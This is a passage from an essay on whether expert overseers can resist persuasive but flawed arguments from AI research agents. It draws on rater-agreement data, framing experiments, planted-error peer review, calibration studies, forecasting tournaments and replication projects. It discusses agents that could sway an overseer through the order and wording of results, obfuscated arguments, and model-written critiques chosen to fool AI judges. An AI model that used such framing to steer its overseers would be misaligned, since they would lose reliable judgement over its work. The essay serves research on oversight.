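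The table somewhat overstates how closely the raters agreed, because each person's own final scores are part of the mean. With four raters, the distance from the mean of the other three is a third larger than the distance from the mean of all four, and with six raters it is a fifth larger. Correcting for this would raise the final distances to roughly 0.07 to 0.09. Comparing people in pairs avoids the problem. On the 209 critiques that both Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld had rated, his scores differed from her first ones by 0.139 on average, and the scores of two other raters differed by 0.151 and 0.159 on the critiques they shared with her. GPT-5's scores differed from hers by between 0.20 and 0.21 on each of these sets, so people still agreed with one another more closely than the model agreed with Cooper.

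Cooper also rechecked most of her scores before the discussion began, and her distance from the final mean fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She had AI models' ratings available but felt they added little to a second reading. Part of the improvement may have come from changes to the rubric, since she had given many of her first scores under earlier versions. Still, an overseer who rereads an argument the next day may get a good share of the benefit of a long discussion.

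Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of a text, or different views on how much detail a critique needs to refute the text. Discussion reduced nearly all of them to a gap of 0.3 or less between any two raters. In one case, raters held opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was correct but largely agreed on how strong the critique was. Experts need to be able to do this on an unsettled question, but this example involves only one critique.

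Three disagreements remained large. One concerned a critique of an argument that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critique compares someone born without legs to someone whose government removed their legs just after birth. It would be odd, according to the critique, to say that only the second person is unfree to walk. Four raters gave the critique overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. It has few steps to check, and much of its force depends on whether the reader shares the intuition. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the intuitions people find compelling are often closely related to the conclusions they already hold.

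The raters agreed surprisingly well on the critiques, given that safety researchers who compared research proposals agreed barely more often than chance. This is probably partly because the critiques vary more in quality. Many are plainly bad, and the average overall score is a bit over 0.3, while the proposals had already been through several rounds of filtering. The tasks also differ, since a rater can check whether a critique refutes a text by reading both, but can't tell from a proposal how the experiment will turn out.

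### Reasons to discount the agreement

Four of the six raters helped create the dataset and now belong to the same small team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. People who work together may miss the same flaws, and averaging their scores would not correct for that. The raters also follow a rubric for doubtful cases. For instance, a critique should get a very low score if it refutes only one of two equally plausible readings of a text. This makes the scores more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. The critiques in the test were also in a fixed order, so if reading one affected how people saw the next, it could have shifted everyone's scores in the same direction and been mistaken for agreement.

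Rating one of these short texts and its critique takes 5 to 15 minutes on average, and nearly everything the rater needs is on the page. When an agent presents a case after a week of experiments, the worst flaw may be in something it left out. Cooper and colleagues scored clarity partly because of the related *obfuscated arguments* problem, in which an argument is so complicated that nobody can locate the flaw in it. A rater can mark such a critique down as unclear, but an overseer can't always dismiss an argument just because it is hard to follow.

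About half of the critiques came from AI models. Cooper and colleagues picked some of these from critiques that their best AI judges had rated highly, including some that the judges had overrated. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* shows how badly such critiques can mislead a model. Among critiques that the expert had scored 0.1 or less, Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones. After training on a few hundred expert ratings, it gave none of them such a high score.

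The experts rejected fluent arguments that an AI judge rated excellent. But they could often tell when a model had written a critique, even though the rating tool hid the source, and they may have marked some down for sounding like a machine. Cooper and colleagues also selected the critiques for fooling models. The dataset has no arguments from an agent that had learned from experts' approval, which would produce arguments that experts tend to like.

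No non-experts rated the critiques either, so the study can't measure the expert advantage. It also can't measure protection, because rejecting a bad argument doesn't show that its conclusion is false, and a good argument can have a false conclusion. Experts who judge arguments well will be protected only if good arguments lead to true conclusions more often than bad ones do. That seems very likely in general, but nobody can check it on these questions because nobody knows the answers.

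### AI models as judges of arguments

The dataset has grown since the 2025 paper. By August 2026 it was called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) and had 1,461 critiques of 560 texts, with 2,140 ratings. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combine LMCA with two other tests into a single score. LMCA makes up 60% of the index. A test of whether a model's stated beliefs are logically consistent and a set of decision theory questions with known answers make up 20% each.

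LMCA scores are now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. This replaces the distance measure from the paper. Cooper and colleagues estimate that a model with perfect judgement would score only about 85, because the experts' ratings contain random errors. On the other two tests it could score 100 or close to it, so the ceiling for the whole index is about 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91. As of 10 August 2026, the best model was Claude Opus 5, with 73.6 (give or take 2.1). Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected models to start approaching the ceiling on LMCA about a year later.

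An LMCA ceiling of 85 suggests that experts agree far more than they would by chance, but still have a lot of room to disagree about individual arguments. If two sets of ratings each have a correlation of 0.85 with perfect ratings, and their errors are unrelated, their correlation with each other is about 0.72. The ceiling is estimated from how well the raters agree, so it can't account for mistakes they all make. If a model noticed a flaw that every expert had missed, its score would go down.

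### Philosophers and the order of cases

When an argument depends on an example, like the one about the missing legs, the reader has to rely on intuition. In many experiments, ordinary people's intuitions have shifted with details that shouldn't matter. Some philosophers reply that their training protects them, which is known as the *expertise defence*. According to Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), this defence requires philosophers' intuitions to be both different from other people's and less open to irrelevant influences.

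Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this by changing the order in which people read moral dilemmas. The order affected professional philosophers' judgements about as much as those of the comparison groups. Their follow-up, *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), gave expertise a better chance to help by using cases that most philosophers know well and asking half of the participants to think carefully and consider other versions of each case. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

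In one scenario, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone flips a switch to send it down a side track, where it kills one person instead. In another, someone saves the five by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. Of the people who read about the switch first, 24% gave both actions the same moral rating, compared with 45% of those who read about the push first. Having just condemned the push, they judged the switch more harshly. The philosophers shifted about as much as everyone else. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated their two scenarios equally was 26% or 56%, depending on the order. This shift was larger than the one among other philosophers, though the difference could be due to chance.

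Another set of questions varied only the wording. In one, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme will certainly save 200 of them, and the other has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Half of the participants read the same choice in terms of how many would die. Across this case and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when they read about deaths, and 32% when they read about lives saved. Among the non-philosophers, the figures were 83% and 43%.

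We can see that something has gone wrong here without knowing which programme is better, because two descriptions of the same choice should get the same answer. Chance decided who read which description, so the gap of 47 points means that at least 47% of the philosophers would have answered differently if they had read the other one. Mandel has suggested that this might be reasonable, because people could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the effect should then have been equally strong in the second case each person read, and weaker among experts who knew that the numbers were meant to be exact, but neither was true.

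Telling people to reflect roughly doubled the time they took but did not reduce the effect of order or wording. Philosophers who said they were experts on these problems, or already had a stable opinion about them, did no better, although those groups were small enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit. The results for general principles were less clear. In 2012, the order of the cases affected whether philosophers later endorsed the principle that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. That effect did not recur in 2015, when 59% endorsed the principle after one order and 62% after the other.

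Other research on philosophers supports this. Daily Nous, a news site for the profession, reports in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* that later studies have confirmed the findings on order. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, by Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), links experts' views on free will to their personalities. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich found that philosophers judged a scenario differently depending on whether it was about themselves or someone else. The effect was about as large as in non-philosophers, but in the opposite direction.

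Philosophers do have an advantage on some tasks. In a sample of 4,000 people described in *One Way To Do Philosophy*, those with philosophical training did up to three times better on tests such as the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of sums whose obvious answers are wrong. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 1991 study by Kuhn in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence much better than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. These differences may arise partly because people who already reason well choose to study philosophy. But they support the idea that experts can be better than others at checking the steps of an argument without having more stable intuitions about cases.

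This helps reconcile the philosophers' results with those of Cooper and colleagues. The raters mostly had to decide whether one claim undermined another, while the philosophers in the order experiments had to say how bad an action seemed, with no argument to check. An overseer does both kinds of task. She can check whether an agent's conclusion follows from its results, but she also has to decide whether those results seem promising, and the agent chooses their order and wording. For example, it could say that a probe catches 19 out of 20 deceptive transcripts or that it misses 1 in 20. Trying to imagine the other description did not help the philosophers, so it may be safer to give a colleague a summary with the opposite order and wording and see whether they reach the same verdict.

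### Errors planted in medical papers

Raters can agree on a critique and all be wrong, so a better test would use arguments with flaws the experimenters already know. Medical journals have run tests like this by adding errors to a paper and sending it to their usual reviewers, who don't know the true answer to the paper's question.

In *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers and asking them to sign their reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that a journal had accepted. The 221 reviewers who sent back reports commented on two of them on average. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues put nine major errors into each of three papers. Their 607 reviewers found an average of 2.58 in the first, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.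 Training the reviewers between papers had only a small effect.

These rates, from 25% to 33%, probably understate what the reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who finds a fatal flaw may reject the paper without listing its other errors. But this can't fully explain the low rates, since reviewers in the 2008 study who did not reject a paper found fewer errors than those who did. Reviewers most often found biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who rejected a paper reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't.

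Such reviewers protect less against an argument with few flaws. Suppose a reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing each major error, independently of the others. She will notice at least one of nine errors about 95% of the time, and one may be enough for her to reject the paper. If the paper has only one error, she will miss it 71% of the time. In the earlier example, an expert who caught half of all bad arguments could raise her confidence from 40% to 55% after hearing a convincing argument. If she catches only 29% of bad arguments, she should raise it to about 46%. Real errors are not equally easy to find, and an overseer can spend more time on an argument than most reviewers spend on a paper, but reviewers are still much more likely to catch a sloppy argument than one with a single well-hidden mistake.

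Reviewers missed most of the planted errors, even though the errors mostly broke established rules for running a trial, which medical reviewers should know. In a young field with fewer agreed rules, a reviewer may also have trouble deciding whether something is an error. But neither study gave the papers to non-experts, who might have found almost none of the errors, so the expert advantage could still be large.

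### Reviewers who had already done the research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe a recent case in which experts rejected AI-written research. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers by human researchers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a certain kind of model is given data that no longer resembles what it was built for. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and separate funds for computing. An author of each original paper then reviewed the result as if for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

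The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 ("Reject" and "Strong Reject") and were confident in both verdicts. The agents had done all the engineering, but they had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and given up on the most ambitious ones within hours. In the project on changing data, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and argued that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy".

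A careful reader could find that flaw without knowing whether a useful signal exists. An AI reviewer working for the agent had already found it, noting that failing with six hand-designed statistics did not establish the general claim. The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but mixed them with a long list of minor ones. Kirgis and colleagues think this is partly why the agents added caveats instead of starting again. The experts knew which objections mattered most, a skill close to judging "centrality" in the LMCA rubric.

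However, the experts also had an answer already. Nguyen's team had spent months on the question and had answered it with its own method, so Nguyen had good reason to doubt the agent's claim before checking the agent's argument. An overseer who directs new research seldom has an answer beforehand, because she is using the agent to find one.

The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, might have preferred their own approach, and were co-authors of the study. Both papers were bad, so reviewers who rejected everything would have given the same verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues make this point about the AI reviewers, whose accuracy they say they can't establish, and it also applies to the human reviewers. There is some sign that the humans were more discriminating than that, since they praised the literature reviews and found a few minor results interesting.

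The agents also made little effort to persuade anyone. They dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them, and wrote so densely that Kirgis and colleagues asked for a more readable version before the experts reviewed it. The reviewers therefore faced a fairly honest but badly written case for a weak conclusion. A more informative test would give the same papers, along with some good papers on the same questions, to specialists who have not seen the original results, and have an agent defend each paper. Specialists who still rejected the bad papers and accepted the good ones would have to be judging the arguments.

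## Whether experts know what they do not know

An expert who can't find the flaw in an argument may still realise that the question is unsettled. If she holds her view tentatively, a clever argument should do limited harm, because she will want more evidence before acting on it. In the earlier example, the expert who knew she caught only half of the bad arguments made better forecasts than the one who believed she caught nine in ten. Experts who know how often they miss flaws might therefore be fairly safe on unsettled questions, even if they aren't especially good at finding them.

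### How to measure calibration

*Calibration* is the match between a person's stated confidence and their accuracy. If someone is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims they make with 70% confidence should turn out to be true. To measure calibration, a researcher collects many of a person's predictions, waits for the outcomes, groups the predictions by stated confidence, and counts how many in each group came true.

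Suppose an overseer has predicted the results of 130 experiments.

| Her confidence | Predictions | Came true | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 31 | 62% |
| 75% | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| 95% | 40 | 30 | 75% |

She is well calibrated at 60%, and the small gap at 75% could easily be chance. At 95% she is badly overconfident. She was wrong ten times in 40, when she should have been wrong about twice. She can correct for this by treating near certainty as about a 75% chance. She could not have learned this from a single prediction, since even a perfectly calibrated person is wrong about one in 20 of the things they believe at 95%.

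However, a well-calibrated person can still be a poor judge. If half of all experiments succeed, someone who gives each one a 50% chance of success is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which will work.

### Weather forecasters and political experts

Weather forecasters are the standard example of well-calibrated experts. In a 1977 study of American forecasters, Murphy and Winkler found that it rained about 30% of the time when the forecasters gave a 30% chance of rain, and that their other probabilities were similarly accurate. These forecasters give a probability every day and soon find out whether it rained. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* cites this study, along with Keren's work on bridge players, as evidence that a lot of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback reduces overconfidence. It adds that life rarely provides such feedback, much as Kahneman and Klein concluded about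 intuition.

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Tetlock went on to collect tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they did only a little better than chance and worse than simple rules that extrapolated recent trends. Specialists were no more accurate in their own fields than well-informed non-specialists.

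The experts were also overconfident. Too often, they were wrong about events they had called impossible or nearly certain. The worst forecasters tended to explain everything with one big idea, and they did particularly badly on long-range questions in their own specialties, where they had the most material for building a case. When a forecast failed, experts often said that they had been nearly right or wrong only about the timing, excuses a weather forecaster can't use when it rains on a day forecast to be dry.

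An overseer who is wrong about which research programme will matter in five years will have as much room for such excuses as the experts Tetlock studied.

### Closer guesses, narrower ranges

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, tested whether knowing more about a subject helps people see the limits of their knowledge. They gave 40 questions to 43 information technology (IT) professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. Half the questions were about the IT industry and half were about the university, so each group were the experts on one half and the novices on the other. For each question, participants gave a low and a high number and were supposed to be 90% confident that the truth lay between them.

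When the answer was a percentage, the experts' ranges contained it 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the answer was a quantity, the experts' ranges contained it 43% of the time and the novices' 36%. McKenzie and colleagues suspect this larger gap was an exception, because the true values for the IT industry averaged more than 27 billion and the students may have had trouble making their ranges wide enough for numbers that large.

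The experts did know more, since the middle of their ranges was closer to the truth. But on the percentage questions they also gave narrower ranges, so their ranges contained the truth only about as often as the novices' did. Suppose the true figure is 33%, a novice guesses 30 to 70%, and an expert guesses 20 to 30%. The middle of the novice's range is off by 17 points and the middle of the expert's by only 8, but only the novice's range contains the answer.

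McKenzie and colleagues described the task to another 136 students, who guessed that novices' ranges would contain the truth 48% of the time, which was not far off, and that experts' ranges would do so 75% of the time, which was much too high. A laboratory that relies on an expert overseer could make the same mistake. Her best guess is better than a newcomer's, but when both say they are 90% sure, she is not much more likely to be right.

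These questions test knowledge of settled facts, since somebody could have looked up the answers. McKenzie and colleagues also describe a study by Önkal and co-authors, who asked experts and well-informed novices to predict exchange rates a day and a week ahead, which nobody could look up. The experts predicted the rate and the direction of change more accurately, but they were no better at judging how uncertain their predictions were. Both groups gave ranges that should have contained the eventual rate 90% of the time but contained it only 40 to 56% of the time.

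Professional auditors did much better in a 1982 study, where 93% of the true account balances fell within ranges that were supposed to contain 98%. But the experimenters had trained the auditors in how to state probabilities and let them revise their answers, so it is hard to say how much knowledge of auditing contributed. If the auditors did well mostly because of the training, an overseer could take similar training without learning anything more about AI.

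### Claiming to know invented terms

Feeling knowledgeable can lead people to claim knowledge that nobody could have. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning asked people how well they knew various personal finance terms, including a few invented ones such as "annualized credit". People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about finance claimed to know more about the invented terms, even after the researchers controlled for their scores on a test of real financial knowledge. The link remained when the researchers warned people that some of the terms did not exist.

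Another of their experiments suggests that feeling knowledgeable is partly what leads people to claim knowledge they don't have. An easy geography quiz left people feeling more knowledgeable than a hard one did, and they then claimed more familiarity with places that don't exist. Reading an agent's clear account of results she already knows might have a similar effect on an overseer, and the agent could then move on to claims she can't assess. This is a guess, since nobody in the experiment was trying to persuade anyone.

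These were mostly ordinary people who thought they knew a lot, not experts. A finance specialist knows the common terms well enough to be suspicious of an unfamiliar one. Fake terms are harder to spot in alignment research, where people coin new terms every few weeks and most of them are real.

### Four months of argument about catastrophe

Nobody argued with the experts in these studies, but in a 2022 tournament people who disagreed on open questions tried to change each other's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran the tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part over four months. Some were experts on one of the threats, and others were *superforecasters*, people whose predictions, mostly about world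 events, had been among the most accurate in earlier tournaments.

Participants worked through four stages, partly in teams. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so everyone had an incentive to argue well. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill at prediction were supposed to lead both groups to agree on good estimates.

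*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" between experts and superforecasters after months of debate and millions of words. They disagreed most about AI. At the end, the typical AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the typical superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. Karger calls it puzzling that rational forecasters with a financial reason to persuade each other did not converge.

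Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues followed this up in April and May 2023 with a smaller, more intensive project, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. All of the concerned group were domain experts, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Participants typically spent dozens of hours reading and debating to find out why they disagreed. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

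The sceptics hardly moved in percentage points, partly because they started so low. Someone at 0.1% who hears an argument with a likelihood ratio of 1.8, as in the earlier example, should go up only to 0.18%. The sceptics' median moved as if everything they heard in two months had a combined ratio of 1.2. The concerned group's ratio was 0.75, which is about as weak in the other direction. Going from 0.12% to 20% would take a ratio of roughly 208, or about nine independent arguments at 1.8 each.

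### Protected or just stubborn

These results count against the idea that experts on open questions will believe whoever argued with them last. The participants mostly kept their views, even though they faced informed opponents who had months to find the best arguments. One would have expected them to change their views much more, judging by the experiments on political persuasion, where the listeners were members of the public.

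But protection also requires accepting good arguments, and at least one group seems to have failed at that. By the end, both sides had seen much the same evidence, and estimates of 20% and 0.12% can hardly both be sensible conclusions from it. The sceptics spent two months rejecting good arguments if the higher figure is about right, and the concerned experts did if the lower one is. A possible excuse is that neither side's arguments were much good, because the disagreement came from general views about how the world changes, which are hard to put into words.

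These experts also held their views fairly firmly. An expert who considered the risk an open question and thought her opponents were about as well informed as she was would have had reason to move quite far towards their view, even without following any of their arguments. But Rosenberg and colleagues had picked people who disagreed strongly, so their participants were probably more set in their views than most experts.

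Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of them. They include questions about three AI benchmarks, which cover competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) and questions about long texts (QuALITY), and about the year in which an AI would first reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome.

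| | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than there was, and the superforecasters were further off. The superforecasters would have done better on these questions if they had listened more to the experts, so at least some of their resistance looks like stubbornness. The four outcomes weren't independent, since someone who underestimates the general speed of AI progress will be wrong about all of them at once, so the errors aren't four separate failures of calibration. If the outcomes had been independent, the experts' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of seeing all four.

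The experts' success in forecasting AI doesn't show that they simply understood things better, because they were too optimistic about climate technology, and by more than the superforecasters were. The typical expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the typical superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in the technologies they study, and in AI that happened to be right.

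Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose scores were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's. The questions were open at the time, so this is a large advantage, but superforecasters had it without specialist knowledge. Much of it may therefore come from skill at forecasting, or from the traits that lead someone to spend four months on a tournament. Neither group beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend.

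The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants leaned towards either side on long-run risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. So far, then, a good record on questions that resolve in three years is little help in deciding whose view of 2100 to trust.

### Expert forecasts of AI progress since then

The institute now surveys AI scientists, economists, company staff and policy experts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes the panel, gives some support to the idea that experts recognise an open question. About half of the variation in their forecasts comes from the uncertainty each expert reports, and about half from disagreement between experts. The experts do give ranges, often wide ones, but if variation here means variance, the combined spread of everyone's forecasts is about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's own. An expert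 who thinks her colleagues are as well informed as she is should probably widen her range by about that much, and she can do so before the answer is known.

Experts' central forecasts have been too low. In late 2025 the typical expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and to reach 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out beneath the article that this meant solving five of 15 problems, so luck may have played some part.

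The next comparison used *time horizons*. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, the typical expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation organisation METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the growth that the typical expert had expected over eight months had therefore occurred within three weeks.

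Forecasters are poorly calibrated if outcomes fall outside their ranges more often than they should. A central forecast that is too low does not by itself show poor calibration, because a calibrated forecaster's central forecasts will be too low half of the time. Todd (2026), a member of the panel, reports a small sample of his own forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Three outcomes fell within his ranges, and two of his forecasts were far too low. For example, he predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

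Todd traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often forecast halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards. This is only one person's account, but one would expect such improvement when feedback arrives within months.

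The errors were larger on questions further from everyday experience. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026 an AI system seems to have solved one, although mathematicians may take years to validate the result.

Not every group underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey in which people predicted scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median was 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills, but the rest were fairly close. Some people have erred in both directions. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), an AI blogger describes a mid-January forecast of time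 horizons that already looked too conservative by early March. According to an earlier post on Planned Obsolescence, the same blogger's forecasts of 2025 benchmark scores had been somewhat too high. Always expecting more progress than the experts do would therefore not have worked in every year.

Events also seem to have changed people's views more than debate did. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the institute's panel rated how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups fell by about half in nine months without an organised debate. This question differs from the one about catastrophe, and the panellists no doubt read arguments as well as results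 between the surveys. Still, the change suggests that at least some people who ignore a good argument will respond to evidence.

### When an AI system is doing the arguing

The forecasters in the persuasion tournament firmly resisted each other's arguments, but an overseer is in a weaker position to resist an agent's. The forecasters had allies who could answer the other side's points, and many had thought about the risks for years and had a view to defend. An overseer may have formed her opinion of a research project that morning, and she usually hears only from the agent, which writes much faster than the forecasters' opponents did.

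We don't know whether she would give way more easily, because no one has yet repeated the tournament with AI systems as the persuaders. But stubbornness would hurt her more than it hurt the superforecasters, because the agent may well be the better forecaster. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance, down from about 20 in the second quarter of 2025.

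This record may not carry over to an overseer's decisions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes ordinary forecasts, such as whether a party will win an election, from conditional ones, such as what its victory would do to the stock market. The Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at conditional questions, and the experts interviewed in the article thought they still trailed the best superforecasters. An overseer's questions are nearly always conditional, such as what will happen if the team keeps building the probe, and whether that would be better than spending the money elsewhere.

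Before the agent begins to argue its case, she could still ask an AI forecaster that had no part in the project for a probability to compare with her own.

### What an overseer can do with well-founded doubt

Calibration is most useful to an overseer when she can get more evidence. In the deception probe example, she starts out 40% confident that the project will work, then hears a convincing argument from the agent. If she knows her own error rate, she should now be about 55% confident, while an overconfident overseer is at 86%. Suppose each will continue the project if she thinks it is more likely than not to work, and a week's trial on a somewhat larger model would give the right verdict 80% of the time.

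| | Before the trial | If it goes well | If it goes badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated overseer | 55% | 83% | 23% |
| Overconfident overseer | 86% | 96% | 60% |

The two overseers have read the same argument and found the same flaws in it, and they differ only in how much they trust themselves. The calibrated one has a good reason to run the trial, since a bad result would lead her to stop. The overconfident one would continue whatever the result, so the trial looks to her like a wasted week.

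She can find out how well calibrated she is by writing down a probability before each experiment and checking it against the result, as the weather forecasters in effect do. This takes little time, and in a project that runs many experiments she could have a hundred results within a few months. It is less clear how far the lesson would extend to questions whose answers come years later or never, because she can check her confidence on those only against whether colleagues agree, as in *TASTE*. Talking with the agent could also worsen her calibration, since the quiz takers who talked with an AI became more confident without becoming more accurate. It would be sensible to write down a second probability after the agent has made its case, and to score the two probabilities separately.

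If no trial is possible, calibration helps much less. Suppose an expert hears 100 arguments that each leave her 55% confident in the conclusion, and 55 of the conclusions are true. She is perfectly calibrated, but if she acts on every conclusion that seems more likely than not, she accepts all 55 true ones and all 45 false ones, and her protection score is zero. To do better, she would need to find flaws in the arguments or get more evidence, so that she could tell the true conclusions from the false ones.

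An overseer can decide in advance what to do when she is unsure. Putting off a decision about the probe for a week does little harm, and asking for one more experiment is usually reasonable. But if an agent argues on Thursday that a model is safe to release on Friday, and she is 55% sure it is, she needs a rule for whether that doubt stops the release. Without one, the release will probably go ahead as scheduled.

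## Replication and review by others

An overseer who can't fault an agent's argument can have others check it. Another laboratory can repeat the experiment, reviewers who have never spoken to the agent can read the work, and colleagues can write down their own estimates before anyone tries to persuade them. If these checks reliably catch the errors that a persuaded expert misses, it matters much less that she is easy to persuade on an unsettled question.

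### What replication has caught

In a *replication*, researchers repeat a study, usually somebody else's, to see whether its result holds. The answer comes from new data, so it doesn't depend on how persuasive the original paper was. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. The 270 researchers used the original materials where they could and asked the original authors to comment on their plans in advance.

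Nearly all the original papers had reported a statistically significant result, meaning that a result at least that strong would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. Only 35 of 97 replications (36%) did, though they were large enough that about 89 should have succeeded if the original effects were real and as big as reported.

Two later projects had more success. Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 experiments with samples about five times as large as the originals. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers 164 papers from 54 journals and is part of SCORE, a research programme funded by the US defence agency DARPA.

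| Project | Original papers | Share that replicated | Size of effect in the replications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration | Psychology, 2008 | 36% | About half the original |
| Camerer and colleagues | Social science in two leading journals, 2010 to 2015 | 62% | About half the original |
| SCORE | Social and behavioural science, 2009 to 2018 | 49% | Less than half the original |

Effects shrank by half or more in all three projects, so the original papers, which reviewers and editors had all accepted, must often have overstated them. A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false, because the second study may have missed a real effect or differed from the first in some way that mattered.

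The record therefore supports replication as a check much more than it supports review. It also gives a reason not to rely on reputation, since the strength of the original evidence predicted replication success in the 2015 project better than the researchers' experience and expertise did.

The main drawback of replication is delay. The psychology papers came out in 2008, the replications took place between late 2011 and the end of 2014, and the results appeared in August 2015. Other researchers had seven years to build on findings that did not hold up.

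Some checks are quicker and need no new data. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises two that SCORE tried. In one, researchers repeated the original analysis of 143 papers on the same data and got at least roughly the same result for 74% of them. The figure was 91% when the original authors had shared both data and code, and 38% when the researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. In the other, at least five analysts reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers, using methods they chose themselves. About 74% of their analyses led to the original conclusion, 24% showed no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% pointed the opposite way.

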